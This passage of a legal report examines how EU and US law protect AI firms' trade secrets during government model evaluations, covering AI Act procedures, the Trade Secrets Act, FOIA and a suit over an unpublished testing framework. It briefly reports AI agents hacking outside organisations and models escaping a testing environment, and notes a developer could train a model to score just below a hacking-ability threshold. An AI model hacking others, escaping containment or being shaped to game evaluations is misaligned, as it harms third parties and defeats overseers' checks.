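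Experts who evaluate general-purpose models have the same cybersecurity and deletion duties as authorities. Article 78 leaves open whether other private contractors have these duties. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the person has or can use information security protocols, and the expert must commit to maintaining them.

Experts must be independent of AI providers and declare their interests. To assess their independence, the Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff or resources; earlier evaluation work for the Commission; and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract with a competitor does not automatically disqualify an expert.

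The firm can submit reasoned observations if it believes that an expert fails the criteria, and the Commission may dismiss the expert if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails them. But the regulation does not require the Commission to tell the firm who the expert is before the evaluation starts, so the firm may object only after the expert has seen the model. The Commission may also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information.

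The regulation has no rule on where experts can work after their appointment ends. Uuk had asked for a 12-month ban on working for general-purpose AI providers, mainly to stop experts from writing favourable assessments in the hope of a job. Such a ban would also have helped to protect secrets. An expert who has studied the example firm's training methods must keep them confidential for life, but can join a competitor the day after the appointment ends. The expert could help the competitor merely by steering its engineers away from methods that had failed at the example firm, and the example firm would find this very hard to prove.

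### Marking information as confidential

The regulation sets out how a firm can claim confidentiality for documents that the Commission obtains for formal proceedings, which can end in a fine. The Commission can evaluate a model before any proceedings begin. Article 78 protects the material it obtains at that stage, but the firm has no set procedure for marking that material as confidential.

Once proceedings are open, the Commission can ask the firm to do the following by a deadline:

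1. identify the passages it considers confidential
2. justify each claim, document by document
3. supply a version with those passages blacked out
4. describe briefly what each blacked-out passage contains

If the firm fails to comply, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. Preparing all this for a 50-gigabyte training log could take weeks, so it would help the firm to mark sensitive passages when it first submits the log.

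The Commission also settles disputes about confidentiality claims. It can reject a claim if the information is not confidential or if there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. The firm then has one week to object. If it does, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision to disclose the information. That decision can take effect one week after the Commission notifies the firm. The firm can ask the General Court to intervene, but a week is very little time to prepare an application.

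In EU competition cases, a hearing officer who is independent of the investigators handles disputes over confidentiality. BSA asked for a similar arbiter under the AI Act, but the Commission did not create one, so it both investigates a firm and decides whether the firm's secrets stay confidential.

### Who can read the file

A firm under investigation can see the Commission's file after it receives the preliminary findings, which set out the case against it. In a case against the example firm, much of the file would be the firm's own material. The risk is greater when the Commission investigates a competitor and asks the example firm for information, such as safety-test results to compare with the competitor's, because the competitor could then see that information in the file.

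The competitor would receive the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. But its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could normally read the whole unredacted file. The Commission must know their names in advance, and they cannot be the competitor's employees at that point. They must not share what they read with anyone who has not signed the terms of disclosure, and they may use it only for that case or related proceedings under the AI Act. The Commission can require them to read some or all documents on its premises.

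Any of these outside advisers who takes a job with the competitor or another firm in the same market within three years after the investigation ends must inform the Commission and give assurances that they will maintain secrecy. The regulation is therefore stricter about the later jobs of advisers who read documents than about those of experts who inspect the model itself.

In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from outside advisers if the likely harm to the firm that supplied it outweighs the document's importance for the defence. A list of the example firm's unpatched flaws should meet this test. The Commission can also disclose whatever is necessary to prove an infringement.

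Customers who build products on a model and complain about its provider have fewer rights. They can express their views before the Commission closes a case that began with their complaint, but the regulation gives them no access to the file.

The regulation neither requires nor forbids the Commission to publish evaluation results. Uuk had asked for summaries with trade secrets removed, so that the public could learn which models the Commission had tested and what it had found. The Commission may therefore decide whether to publish, subject to Article 78 and the EU's law on public access to documents.

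### How the consultation changed the draft

Industry associations mainly wanted narrower access and more rights for firms, while the Future of Life Institute wanted deep access and more openness about the results. The Commission kept nearly all of the access in the draft but conceded more on procedure and outside experts. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* also summarises the draft.

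| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of access | No test linking access to purpose, according to BSA | BSA: only necessary and proportionate access | Access must be "appropriate" to the objectives |
| Weights and source code | Both listed | BSA: remove both | Both still listed |
| Firm's logging | Commission may have it disabled and removed | CCIA Europe and BSA: delete this power | Commission may have it disabled |
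| Experts' interests | No declaration | Uuk: public declarations covering three years | Declaration required |
| Objections to experts | No formal right | CCIA Europe: a right to object | Firms may submit reasoned observations |
| Experts' data security | Commission considers it before appointment | CCIA Europe: strict security and deletion duties | Commission must assess it; Article 78 duties apply |
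| Reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks | At least 21 days |
| Publication of results | No rule | Uuk: redacted summaries | No rule |

The new wording on logging makes only a limited difference, because the firm still has no record of what happened while logging was off. The earlier phrase, "disable and remove", could have meant dismantling the logging system, whereas a firm can turn a disabled system back on after the evaluation.

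The new duties for experts are the most useful change for firms, because they apply to every expert evaluation without the firm having to argue for them successfully. "Appropriate" access is a weaker standard than the "necessary and proportionate" access BSA wanted, though the strict necessity rule in Article 78 still applies to requests for data.

### Has the Commission evaluated a model yet?

The Commission appears not to have carried out any evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026. It doesn't have to announce evaluations, so one could have begun in secret. Its known enforcement work has consisted of requests for information.

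The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

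The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Both firms had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged those documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If the new answers are also insufficient, the AI Office could move on to an evaluation.

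Under the implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for formal proceedings agrees that the Commission may disclose them under its rules on access to the file. If Anthropic volunteered documents in a case against OpenAI, for example, OpenAI's outside advisers could normally read them in full.

The incidents also raised doubts about how early the Commission can inspect a model. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) questioned whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin reported that lawyers consider testing exempt from the Act as research. If they are right, firms may be able to refuse access to some unreleased models.

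ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after the model's release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). But ENISA is separate from the AI Office and has no power of its own to demand access under Article 92.

The AI Office is also considering longer inspections. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside AI firms. In November the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", which give independent evaluators employee-like access to a firm's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The workshop's questions include whether evaluators should see training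 data and be told in advance about new training methods, and on what grounds a firm could redact their reports or delay publication.

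## What does US law forbid officials to disclose?

American officials who read the example firm's data recipe are bound by general laws on business information. Congress has not passed an AI law with a confidentiality article like the EU's Article 78. The main general law is the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority. The Act does not cover most contractors or any foreign inspectors, and Congress can authorise a disclosure by passing another law.

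### Who can commit the crime

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) is a criminal statute that applies to officers and employees of the United States and its departments and agencies. It also covers three outside groups: people acting for the Federal Housing Finance Agency, certain Justice Department agents in antitrust investigations, and private-sector employees assigned to an agency under a staff exchange programme.

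The list includes no other contractors. If CAISI hired a private laboratory to test the example firm's model, the laboratory's engineers would not commit this crime by leaking what they saw, so the firm would depend on the confidentiality terms in the laboratory's contract. But the Act would bind an academic whom CAISI appointed as a temporary federal employee to do the same tests.

The Act restricts when a US official may show the recipe to a foreign inspector, because officials may not make protected information known "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". It would not punish an inspector who leaked the recipe, because foreign inspectors are not US officials. A treaty would therefore need a US law to authorise the transfer, and other rules to bind the inspectors.

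The wording also leaves doubt about whether the Act covers people who have left government. It covers exchange staff whom an agency "is or was" hosting, but it refers to everyone else as "being" an officer or employee. On a strict reading, a CAISI engineer could resign and then describe the recipe to a new employer without breaking the Act. The EU's duty of secrecy, by contrast, expressly continues after officials leave. The federal crime of trade secret theft could apply to the engineer, but prosecutors would have to prove intent. The trade secret theft law does not affect lawful releases under public-records law, according to the U.S. Code's *Construction with other laws*.

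### What the Act protects, and the penalty

The Trade Secrets Act covers information relating to a firm's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work or apparatus, and to its income, profits, losses or spending. The Act applies only if the official received the information through their job, or the agency received it through an investigation or a filed report.

Courts disagree about how much information the Act covers. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., read it in 1987 as covering "practically any commercial or financial data" that a federal employee collects, according to the Department of Justice's *Reverse FOIA*, a guide for government lawyers. In 1984 the appeals court in Chicago had suggested that Congress meant to protect a narrower group of secrets, whose disclosure could devastate their owners. Model weights and the data recipe should qualify on either reading,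 but a planned release date might qualify only on the broader one.

An official who violates the Trade Secrets Act faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their job. Germany has the same maximum prison term for a leak without a motive such as profit. A nearby section of the US Code provides for up to ten years in prison for officials who leak unpublished crop information that could move market prices. That section applies only to people who act "willfully". The Trade Secrets Act doesn't use that word, so its text does not settle whether a careless disclosure is a crime.

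### What counts as "authorized by law"?

The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted these words in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). As a government contractor, Chrysler had to give a defence agency reports about its workforce and its efforts to hire without discrimination. When outsiders requested the reports on two of its plants, the agency decided to release them under Labor Department regulations, and Chrysler sued.

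An agency head can't make a disclosure lawful under the Trade Secrets Act just by approving it. The government had argued that the Act was only a law against leaks and did not bind agency heads. The Court disagreed, because Congress had created the Act in 1948 by combining three older laws, two of which expressly applied to senior officials.

A regulation can authorise disclosure, but only if it meets three conditions:

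1. It is a substantive rule, meaning one that affects people's rights and obligations, and not a policy statement or an internal procedure.
2. It rests on a power that Congress granted, and a court can reasonably conclude that Congress had such a rule in view.
3. The agency followed the procedure that Congress requires, which normally means publishing a proposal and letting the public comment.

The Labor Department's regulations failed the last two requirements. The laws behind them dealt with discrimination and government purchasing, and Congress had not been thinking about the publication of trade secrets when it passed those laws. The department also could not rely on the general power of department heads to manage their own records. It had skipped the formal notice as well.

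CAISI therefore could not authorise the publication of data recipes by posting a transparency policy on its website. Congress could authorise it without mentioning data recipes, because the Court did not require a specific grant of power. Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, a 2024 law firm note, warned that new AI transparency rules might in effect authorise the disclosure of AI trade secrets. The note lists precedents in other industries, including laws that let the Environmental Protection Agency reveal pesticide formulas and let accident investigators publish data that include trade secrets. It also lists laws that forbid disclosure, such as a ban on revealing drug production methods.

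A statute implementing an AI treaty could authorise disclosure in the same way. If Congress told the national authority to send the inspectorate specified training details, an official who sent them would be acting lawfully. If Congress only told the authority to "carry out the treaty", the authority would be wise to issue a regulation, after public comment, setting out what it would send. The firm could then argue in court that Congress had never contemplated the transfer of data recipes. Ratifying the treaty alone might not be enough, because many treaties do not apply as domestic law in US courts until Congress implements them.

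### Public requests and Exemption 4

Anyone can request records from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained "from a person", a term that includes companies.

Courts that have ruled on the point define trade secrets more narrowly here than in ordinary trade secret law. According to *Exemption 4*, another chapter of the Department of Justice's FOIA guide, the information must relate directly to how someone makes a product. The appeals court in Washington refused to treat the features and performance of car airbags as trade secrets. By analogy, the example firm's training code should be a trade secret, but its model's test scores probably would not be. The scores might still qualify as confidential commercial information, the category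 that most court cases concern.

For 45 years, courts generally treated information that a firm had to submit as "confidential" only if disclosure would substantially harm the firm's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the harm test. It reasoned that "confidential" meant private or secret when Congress passed FOIA in 1966.

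The ruling always requires the owner to have kept the information private, but the Court left open whether the government must also have assured the owner of privacy. Trial judges in Washington have treated the lack of an assurance as one factor to weigh, while some judges elsewhere have assumed that a firm needs one. An assurance can be implied, but a firm is likely to lose its claim if the agency announces beforehand that it will publish the information.

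Harm is partly relevant again because FOIA now generally allows agencies to withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest that an exemption protects. The appeals court in New York looks for harm to the firm's commercial or financial interests. A federal trial judge in California instead held that disclosure is harmful in itself, because it destroys the information's privacy. The agency has a heavier burden under the New York approach, because it would have to explain what a competitor could do with the information.

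### Does the exemption cover the government's own test results?

The words "from a person" create a problem for AI testing, because they exclude information the government generates itself. In 1969 a federal court held that data from government tests of hearing aids were not obtained from a person, because government staff had run the tests with government equipment and only the hearing aids had come from outside.

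CAISI's work can look very similar to the hearing-aid case. The firm supplies a model, and government staff test it and record what they find. By that case's reasoning, Exemption 4 would not cover a list of flaws that CAISI discovered itself, even though the list might be more dangerous than anything the firm submitted.

In a later case that supports the firm, an appeals court protected inspectors' notes on the weight, colour, size and sugar content of raisins they had examined at a processing plant. Courts have also protected government documents that summarise a company's data or would let a reader work it out. A CAISI report that revealed the data recipe would therefore be fairly safe from disclosure. A report on CAISI's own attacks on the model is harder to classify.

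If no FOIA exemption applies to a record, the agency must release it. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, would not prevent the release, because a release that FOIA requires is "authorized by law". If one exemption does not apply, the agency would have to rely on another to withhold the record, such as the one for properly classified information.

### Notice before release

A firm can object to a release only if it knows about the request. The White House (1987) addressed this in Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed. The order tells agencies to let firms mark confidential information when they submit it or within a reasonable time afterwards. If someone requests marked records and the agency thinks it may have to disclose them, the procedure is as follows:

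1. The agency notifies the firm.
2. The firm has a reasonable period to object to the release of specific parts and to give all its reasons.
3. If the agency decides to release the records anyway, it explains in writing why it rejected the objections.
4. The agency sends this explanation a reasonable number of days before the release date.

The order has no fixed deadlines, so each agency sets its own. The Labor Department, whose regulations failed in *Chrysler*, now applies the order to every FOIA release of confidential commercial information, according to *Confidential commercial information* in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations.

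If the example firm had the chance to mark its training log and did not, the agency need not notify it unless the agency has substantial reason to expect competitive harm. The agency can also skip the notice if a law other than FOIA requires the disclosure. A treaty statute could be such a law, so the firm might not learn of a transfer abroad unless Congress added a separate duty to notify it.

The order also gives firms no right they can enforce in court. Its definition of confidential information still uses the "substantial competitive harm" test, which the Supreme Court dropped in 2019. An agency that followed the order's wording closely might fail to notify a firm about information that Exemption 4 now protects.

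### Suing to stop a release

FOIA does not allow a firm to block a release. In *Chrysler*, the Supreme Court held that the exemptions permit agencies to withhold records but do not require them to. The Trade Secrets Act does not let firms sue either, because it is a criminal law. But a firm can bring what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA suit under the Administrative Procedure Act. That act lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions, including a decision to release records in violation of the Trade Secrets Act.

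A company has little time to sue, because a court won't hear the case until the agency has made a final decision to release the records, and suing is too late once they are public. Chrysler sued on the day the agency planned to release the first documents, and a judge temporarily blocked the release.

The firm must also prove that the law forbids disclosure. Judges normally consider only the evidence the agency had, so a firm that sends a two-line objection generally can't add expert testimony later. PTC Therapeutics lost its European case for much the same reason. The example firm should explain at the notice stage what a competitor could learn from each part of the recipe.

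Before 2019, the appeals court in Washington made these suits easier to win by holding that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4. Under that holding, an agency must withhold any exempt business information unless another law authorises its release. It is less certain that the Act still reaches that far since *Argus Leader* widened the exemption. The appeals court in San Francisco noted the question in 2022 but did not answer it. If the Act is narrower than the exemption, agencies could choose to release some information that is confidential but not very sensitive, and firms would have no obvious way to stop them.

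### The Defense Production Act

Three other laws protect particular submissions more strongly. The first covers information that the government compels a firm to provide. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to administer the Act or to study whether US industry can support national defence. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to order developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the power remains available. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) shows that the administration was still using the Act to fund energy projects in October 2026. If the Act lapsed, the power to obtain information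 would continue for two years.

Under Section 705, a firm gets protection by asking for confidential treatment and doesn't have to show that the information is a trade secret. The penalty of up to a year in prison, a $10,000 fine or both applies to "any person" who willfully discloses the information, which should include the contractors and former officials whom the Trade Secrets Act may not cover. The firm can also keep original documents at their usual location if it gives the government a certified copy or the two agree on a statement of what the documents contain. For model weights, an agreed statement would be much safer than a copy.

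The main weakness is that the President can lift the protection by determining that secrecy is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The section does not require the President to warn the firm first. A president who wanted to share training details with allied governments might well do so.

### Critical infrastructure information

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information about the security of essential systems, such as power grids and banking networks, that is not normally public. To qualify, a firm must submit the information voluntarily to the Department of Homeland Security with a written statement claiming protection. The information is then exempt from FOIA, and officials who knowingly leak it face the same penalties as under the Trade Secrets Act.

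This law also limits how the government uses what it receives. Without the firm's written consent, nobody may use information submitted in good faith directly against the firm in a civil lawsuit, and officials may use it only for purposes related to protecting infrastructure. The law makes exceptions for criminal investigations and for Congress.

A list of unpatched flaws in a model that runs part of a power company's network could qualify. The data recipe probably would not, because it has little to do with the security of infrastructure. The protection also depends on who receives the list, and sending it only to CAISI would not trigger the protection because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. If an agency learned about the flaws independently, the law would not restrict what it did with that knowledge.

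A related law from 2015 protects firms from liability when they share information about cyber threats. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that these protections were due to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acted. Banks, utilities and other industries wanted an extension to 2035. AI firms that plan to report flaws for years to come can't rely on a protection that Congress renews for short periods.

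### Research agreements

The third law, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, applies to cooperative research and development agreements, in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner such as a company do research together. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, can sign these agreements. The law forbids disclosing trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the laboratory obtains from its partner during the research.

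It can also avoid the hearing-aid problem. For up to five years, the laboratory may protect results of the joint research from disclosure, including under FOIA, if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. A list of flaws found in joint research by CAISI and the firm could therefore stay secret even if government staff did all the testing. Five years is probably enough for most flaws, since firms will have fixed them or retired the model by then.

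Of the three laws, this one best suits voluntary model testing. But the protection for joint results is optional, so the firm should have the agreement require it. The work must also qualify as cooperative research, and a simple contract for testing services might not qualify.

### Other agencies, Congress and government purchasing

The Trade Secrets Act contains no express exception for sharing between federal agencies, but government lawyers have read a similar law as allowing it. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that the secrecy clause in an earlier export-control law barred the Commerce Department from disclosing confidential trade information to the public, but not to other federal agencies. It also concluded that Commerce could give some of this information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies without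 first deciding that doing so served the national interest.

That opinion doesn't directly govern CAISI's files, but the same argument could be made about them. Congress has written a stricter rule before. From 1953 until 1992, section 705 of the Defense Production Act barred the disclosure of certain price-control records even to other federal agencies, except the Justice Department in some cases. No similar rule applies to AI. The Trade Secrets Act still binds the receiving agency's employees, because they are federal employees too.

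Firms have less protection against disclosure to Congress. FOIA's exemptions do not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress. The Trade Secrets Act does not mention congressional demands, whereas the next section of the US Code, on bank examinations, expressly permits disclosures that Congress or its committees direct. A firm could argue that Congress deliberately left that permission out of the Trade Secrets Act. A committee would reply that its constitutional power to investigate authorizes the disclosure, and agencies have usually had more reason to fear a committee than a firm. Once members of Congress have the information, they could read it aloud in a debate or hearing without facing prosecution, because the Constitution protects what they say there.

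The Trade Secrets Act also punishes disclosure but not use. An agency that received the firm's safety tests could use them to open an investigation, and officials who buy AI systems could use them to choose a competitor's product. Neither use would necessarily reveal anything to the public. The infrastructure law restricts such uses, but for most other submissions the firm needs its agreement with the agency to restrict them.

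### When could an official release the data recipe?

Suppose the example firm voluntarily gives CAISI its data recipe, marks the sensitive passages and receives a written promise of confidentiality. A journalist then requests the recipe under FOIA.

The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information Is Confidential* begins with whether the submitter customarily keeps the information private. The firm can show that few employees have access to the file and that all of them have signed confidentiality agreements. It should put these facts in a sworn statement, because courts have rejected vague or second-hand evidence. CAISI's written promise provides the assurance of privacy. The firm can also easily explain the harm from disclosure, since a competitor could copy the data mixture without paying for the experiments behind it.

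CAISI may therefore withhold the sensitive passages under Exemption 4. The Trade Secrets Act then requires it to withhold them, because the recipe relates to the firm's processes and no other law authorises its release. An official who emailed the recipe to the journalist would commit a crime.

An official could lawfully release the recipe in other circumstances:

- The firm has already published the same details in a technical report, so they are no longer private.
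- The firm has given the government permission to release the document. One appeals court held that such permission ends a document's secrecy under Exemption 4, so a careless clause in a testing agreement could be costly.
- CAISI told the firm before receiving the recipe that it would publish it.
- Congress has passed a law that authorises publication, directly or through a valid regulation.

Age can also weaken the case for secrecy. If methods kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a given result would halve about every eight months, falling by a factor of about 64 over four years. A competitor would gain little from a method that old, and CAISI might struggle to show that releasing it would harm the firm. Executive Order 12600 allows agencies to let confidentiality markings expire, so the firm should check whether its markings have an end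 date and renew them for any methods it still uses.

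## What protects models that firms submit to American and British testing?

Firms that submit models to CAISI or AISI rely mainly on voluntary agreements, and little is publicly known about their secrecy terms. An American executive order from June 2026 provides for confidentiality but gives firms no right to enforce it. In Britain, the main criminal law on official secrets covers few commercial secrets, so firms depend largely on the civil law of confidence.

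### CAISI's agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these memoranda of understanding gave it access to major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart when giving the firms feedback, so officials of both governments were likely to see some of the findings.

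In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The new agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and other research. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Losing such a model would be more dangerous than losing the public version, because it answers requests the public version refuses.

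NIST's announcements describe this access but not the secrecy terms. They don't state how long CAISI may keep its results, whether it must tell a firm about a breach, or whether another agency can use the findings for its own purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. A firm negotiating with CAISI therefore can't easily find out whether a competitor got better terms.

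A firm's protection also depends on the legal form of its agreement with CAISI. A memorandum of understanding may only record what the parties intend to do, in which case the firm can't sue if CAISI breaks it. A cooperative research agreement would give the firm statutory protection for trade secrets and joint results.

CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) in March 2026 with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computation. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research on testing AI systems while the model, the data or the test questions stay confidential. With such software, a tester can typically send a test to the machine that holds the model and receive only the results the owner has agreed to release. If the method works for large models, officials would need to see much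 less proprietary information. But the agreement covers research and isn't evidence that CAISI already tests models this way.

### Did model weights change hands?

None of the announcements from NIST, OpenAI or Anthropic mentions a transfer of weights. They describe other kinds of access, much of it through documents and conversation. Anthropic gave government testers details of how its safeguards work and the specific requests its content policy prohibits, and kept channels open for daily communication during critical phases. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI says this helped the testers understand the system's architecture.

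Testers could have done all this while the weights stayed on the firms' servers. But the May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, which could require a copy of the weights. Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so a tester on one can't query the firm's ordinary servers. Someone has to install the model there, either on a government machine or on a cloud company's servers for classified work.

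In the first case, the firm would depend on the government's security. In the second, it might keep some control, for example by having its own cleared employees manage the installation. NIST has not said which arrangement CAISI uses, so a transfer of weights is plausible but unproven.

### What Executive Order 14409 promises

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities.

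Section 3(b)(ii), published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The access must be subject to "appropriate" requirements on six subjects:

- confidentiality
- cybersecurity
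- insider risk
- protection of intellectual property
- use
- nondisclosure

These requirements could address most of the ways a firm can lose a secret. Cybersecurity rules should make it harder for hackers to steal secrets, and insider-risk rules should make it harder for officials to sell them. The requirement on use could help firms most, because the Trade Secrets Act punishes only disclosure. A strict rule could stop the NSA from using a flaw it found during a safety test to break into foreign computers that run the model.

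But the order doesn't define "appropriate". It also doesn't mention weights or copies, require agencies to delete what they receive, or give the firm a right to inspect the agencies' security. Suppose the example firm plans to give its model to several power companies on 1 March. The government could have access from 30 January, and the order wouldn't require it to delete its files on 1 March or later.

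The order also involves more agencies than CAISI's agreements do. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work on the framework, and the Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service warned that participating firms might face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and safety tests, and that attackers might target federal systems that hold so much sensitive information.

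### Why a firm can't enforce the order

Section 5(c) states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, its officials or any other person, which is standard wording in executive orders. So if an agency kept a copy of the example firm's model for a year or let uncleared staff use it, the firm couldn't sue for a breach of section 3(b)(ii).

The firm would need another legal basis. It could rely on a binding agreement with the agency, if it had negotiated one, or sue to stop a planned disclosure that would violate the Trade Secrets Act. The order can't weaken that Act, since section 5(b) requires agencies to follow existing law. But the Act would not protect the firm against poor security or excessive copying, so the firm should insist on a contract that covers both.

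A firm's ability to insist on secrecy terms depends on whether it can refuse to take part. Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. But the government can apply pressure in other ways. In June 2026 it imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that, as ITPro reported, essentially banned foreign users from both models. A developer that fears similar restrictions may accept weaker secrecy terms.

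### The suit over the unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. According to the AI Now Institute, only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, could see the details. Some details leaked, including an exemption reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could qualify.

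On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four bodies for records under FOIA: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), the group first asked for the complete text of the framework. It also wanted to know who took part, on what terms and under what legal authority.

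Protect Democracy (2026) told the court that the Treasury and the export-control bureau had not acknowledged the request by the start of September. The science office had replied that it could not accept requests sent as attachments and asked the group to paste the text into an email.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks". Congress might soon have to decide on a related reauthorisation, and two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would not know what conditions the government had attached to those companies' products.

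In a status report filed on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

1. the text of the framework
2. records given to AI companies that set out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities
3. documents identifying the trusted partners
4. records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

The government had agreed that month to produce records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it sent a letter and an index instead, and withheld all 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the contents of the index, which add up to 60 pages:

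| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified information, and the letter warned of "grave damage to national security". Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy, in this case the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information. Exemption 5 covers certain privileged government communications, including legal advice and discussions before a decision. The index lists no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of early November.

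### How strong are the government's reasons?

The government's best case for secrecy concerns the 28 messages. It argues that the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists that firms submitted to ONCD. A competitor could use such a list to approach a firm's most important customers. Government staff wrote the messages, but courts have applied Exemption 4 to government documents that reveal what a company submitted.

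Exemption 3 is harder to justify for these messages. The 2015 law mainly protects technical information about cyber threats and defences that firms share with the government, and a customer list doesn't obviously qualify. The law is due to expire on 11 December, but this should matter little to the case because its protections continue for information shared before then.

The framework is different because the government wrote it to explain its own process. Parts of it may deserve classification. For example, if it includes the threshold for dangerous hacking ability, a developer could train a model to score just below it. But FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. It seems unlikely that all seven pages are too sensitive to release, especially any that cover confidentiality or how a firm applies.

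ONCD had also already shown a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which reportedly submitted joint edits, according to the Data Privacy and Security Insider blog. If that draft was classified, the companies' representatives needed security clearances to read it. If it was unclassified, the government would have to explain why the final version differs enough to be secret.

Exemption 5 is also a doubtful basis for withholding a finished policy. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that agencies can't use the privilege for internal deliberations to withhold the rules they apply. The separate privilege for presidential communications may be a stronger basis because it can cover final documents.

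Withholding the draft executive order is a more typical use of Exemption 5, since the draft predates the decision and includes discussions with government lawyers. But the government identified this draft as its record of the legal authority for both programmes. The published order cites only the President's authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States, without naming a statute, so the public still doesn't know which law, if any, the government relies on.

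### Secret models and secret rules

Gold (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked President Trump to publish the White House framework for testing AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the framework was still unpublished that month.

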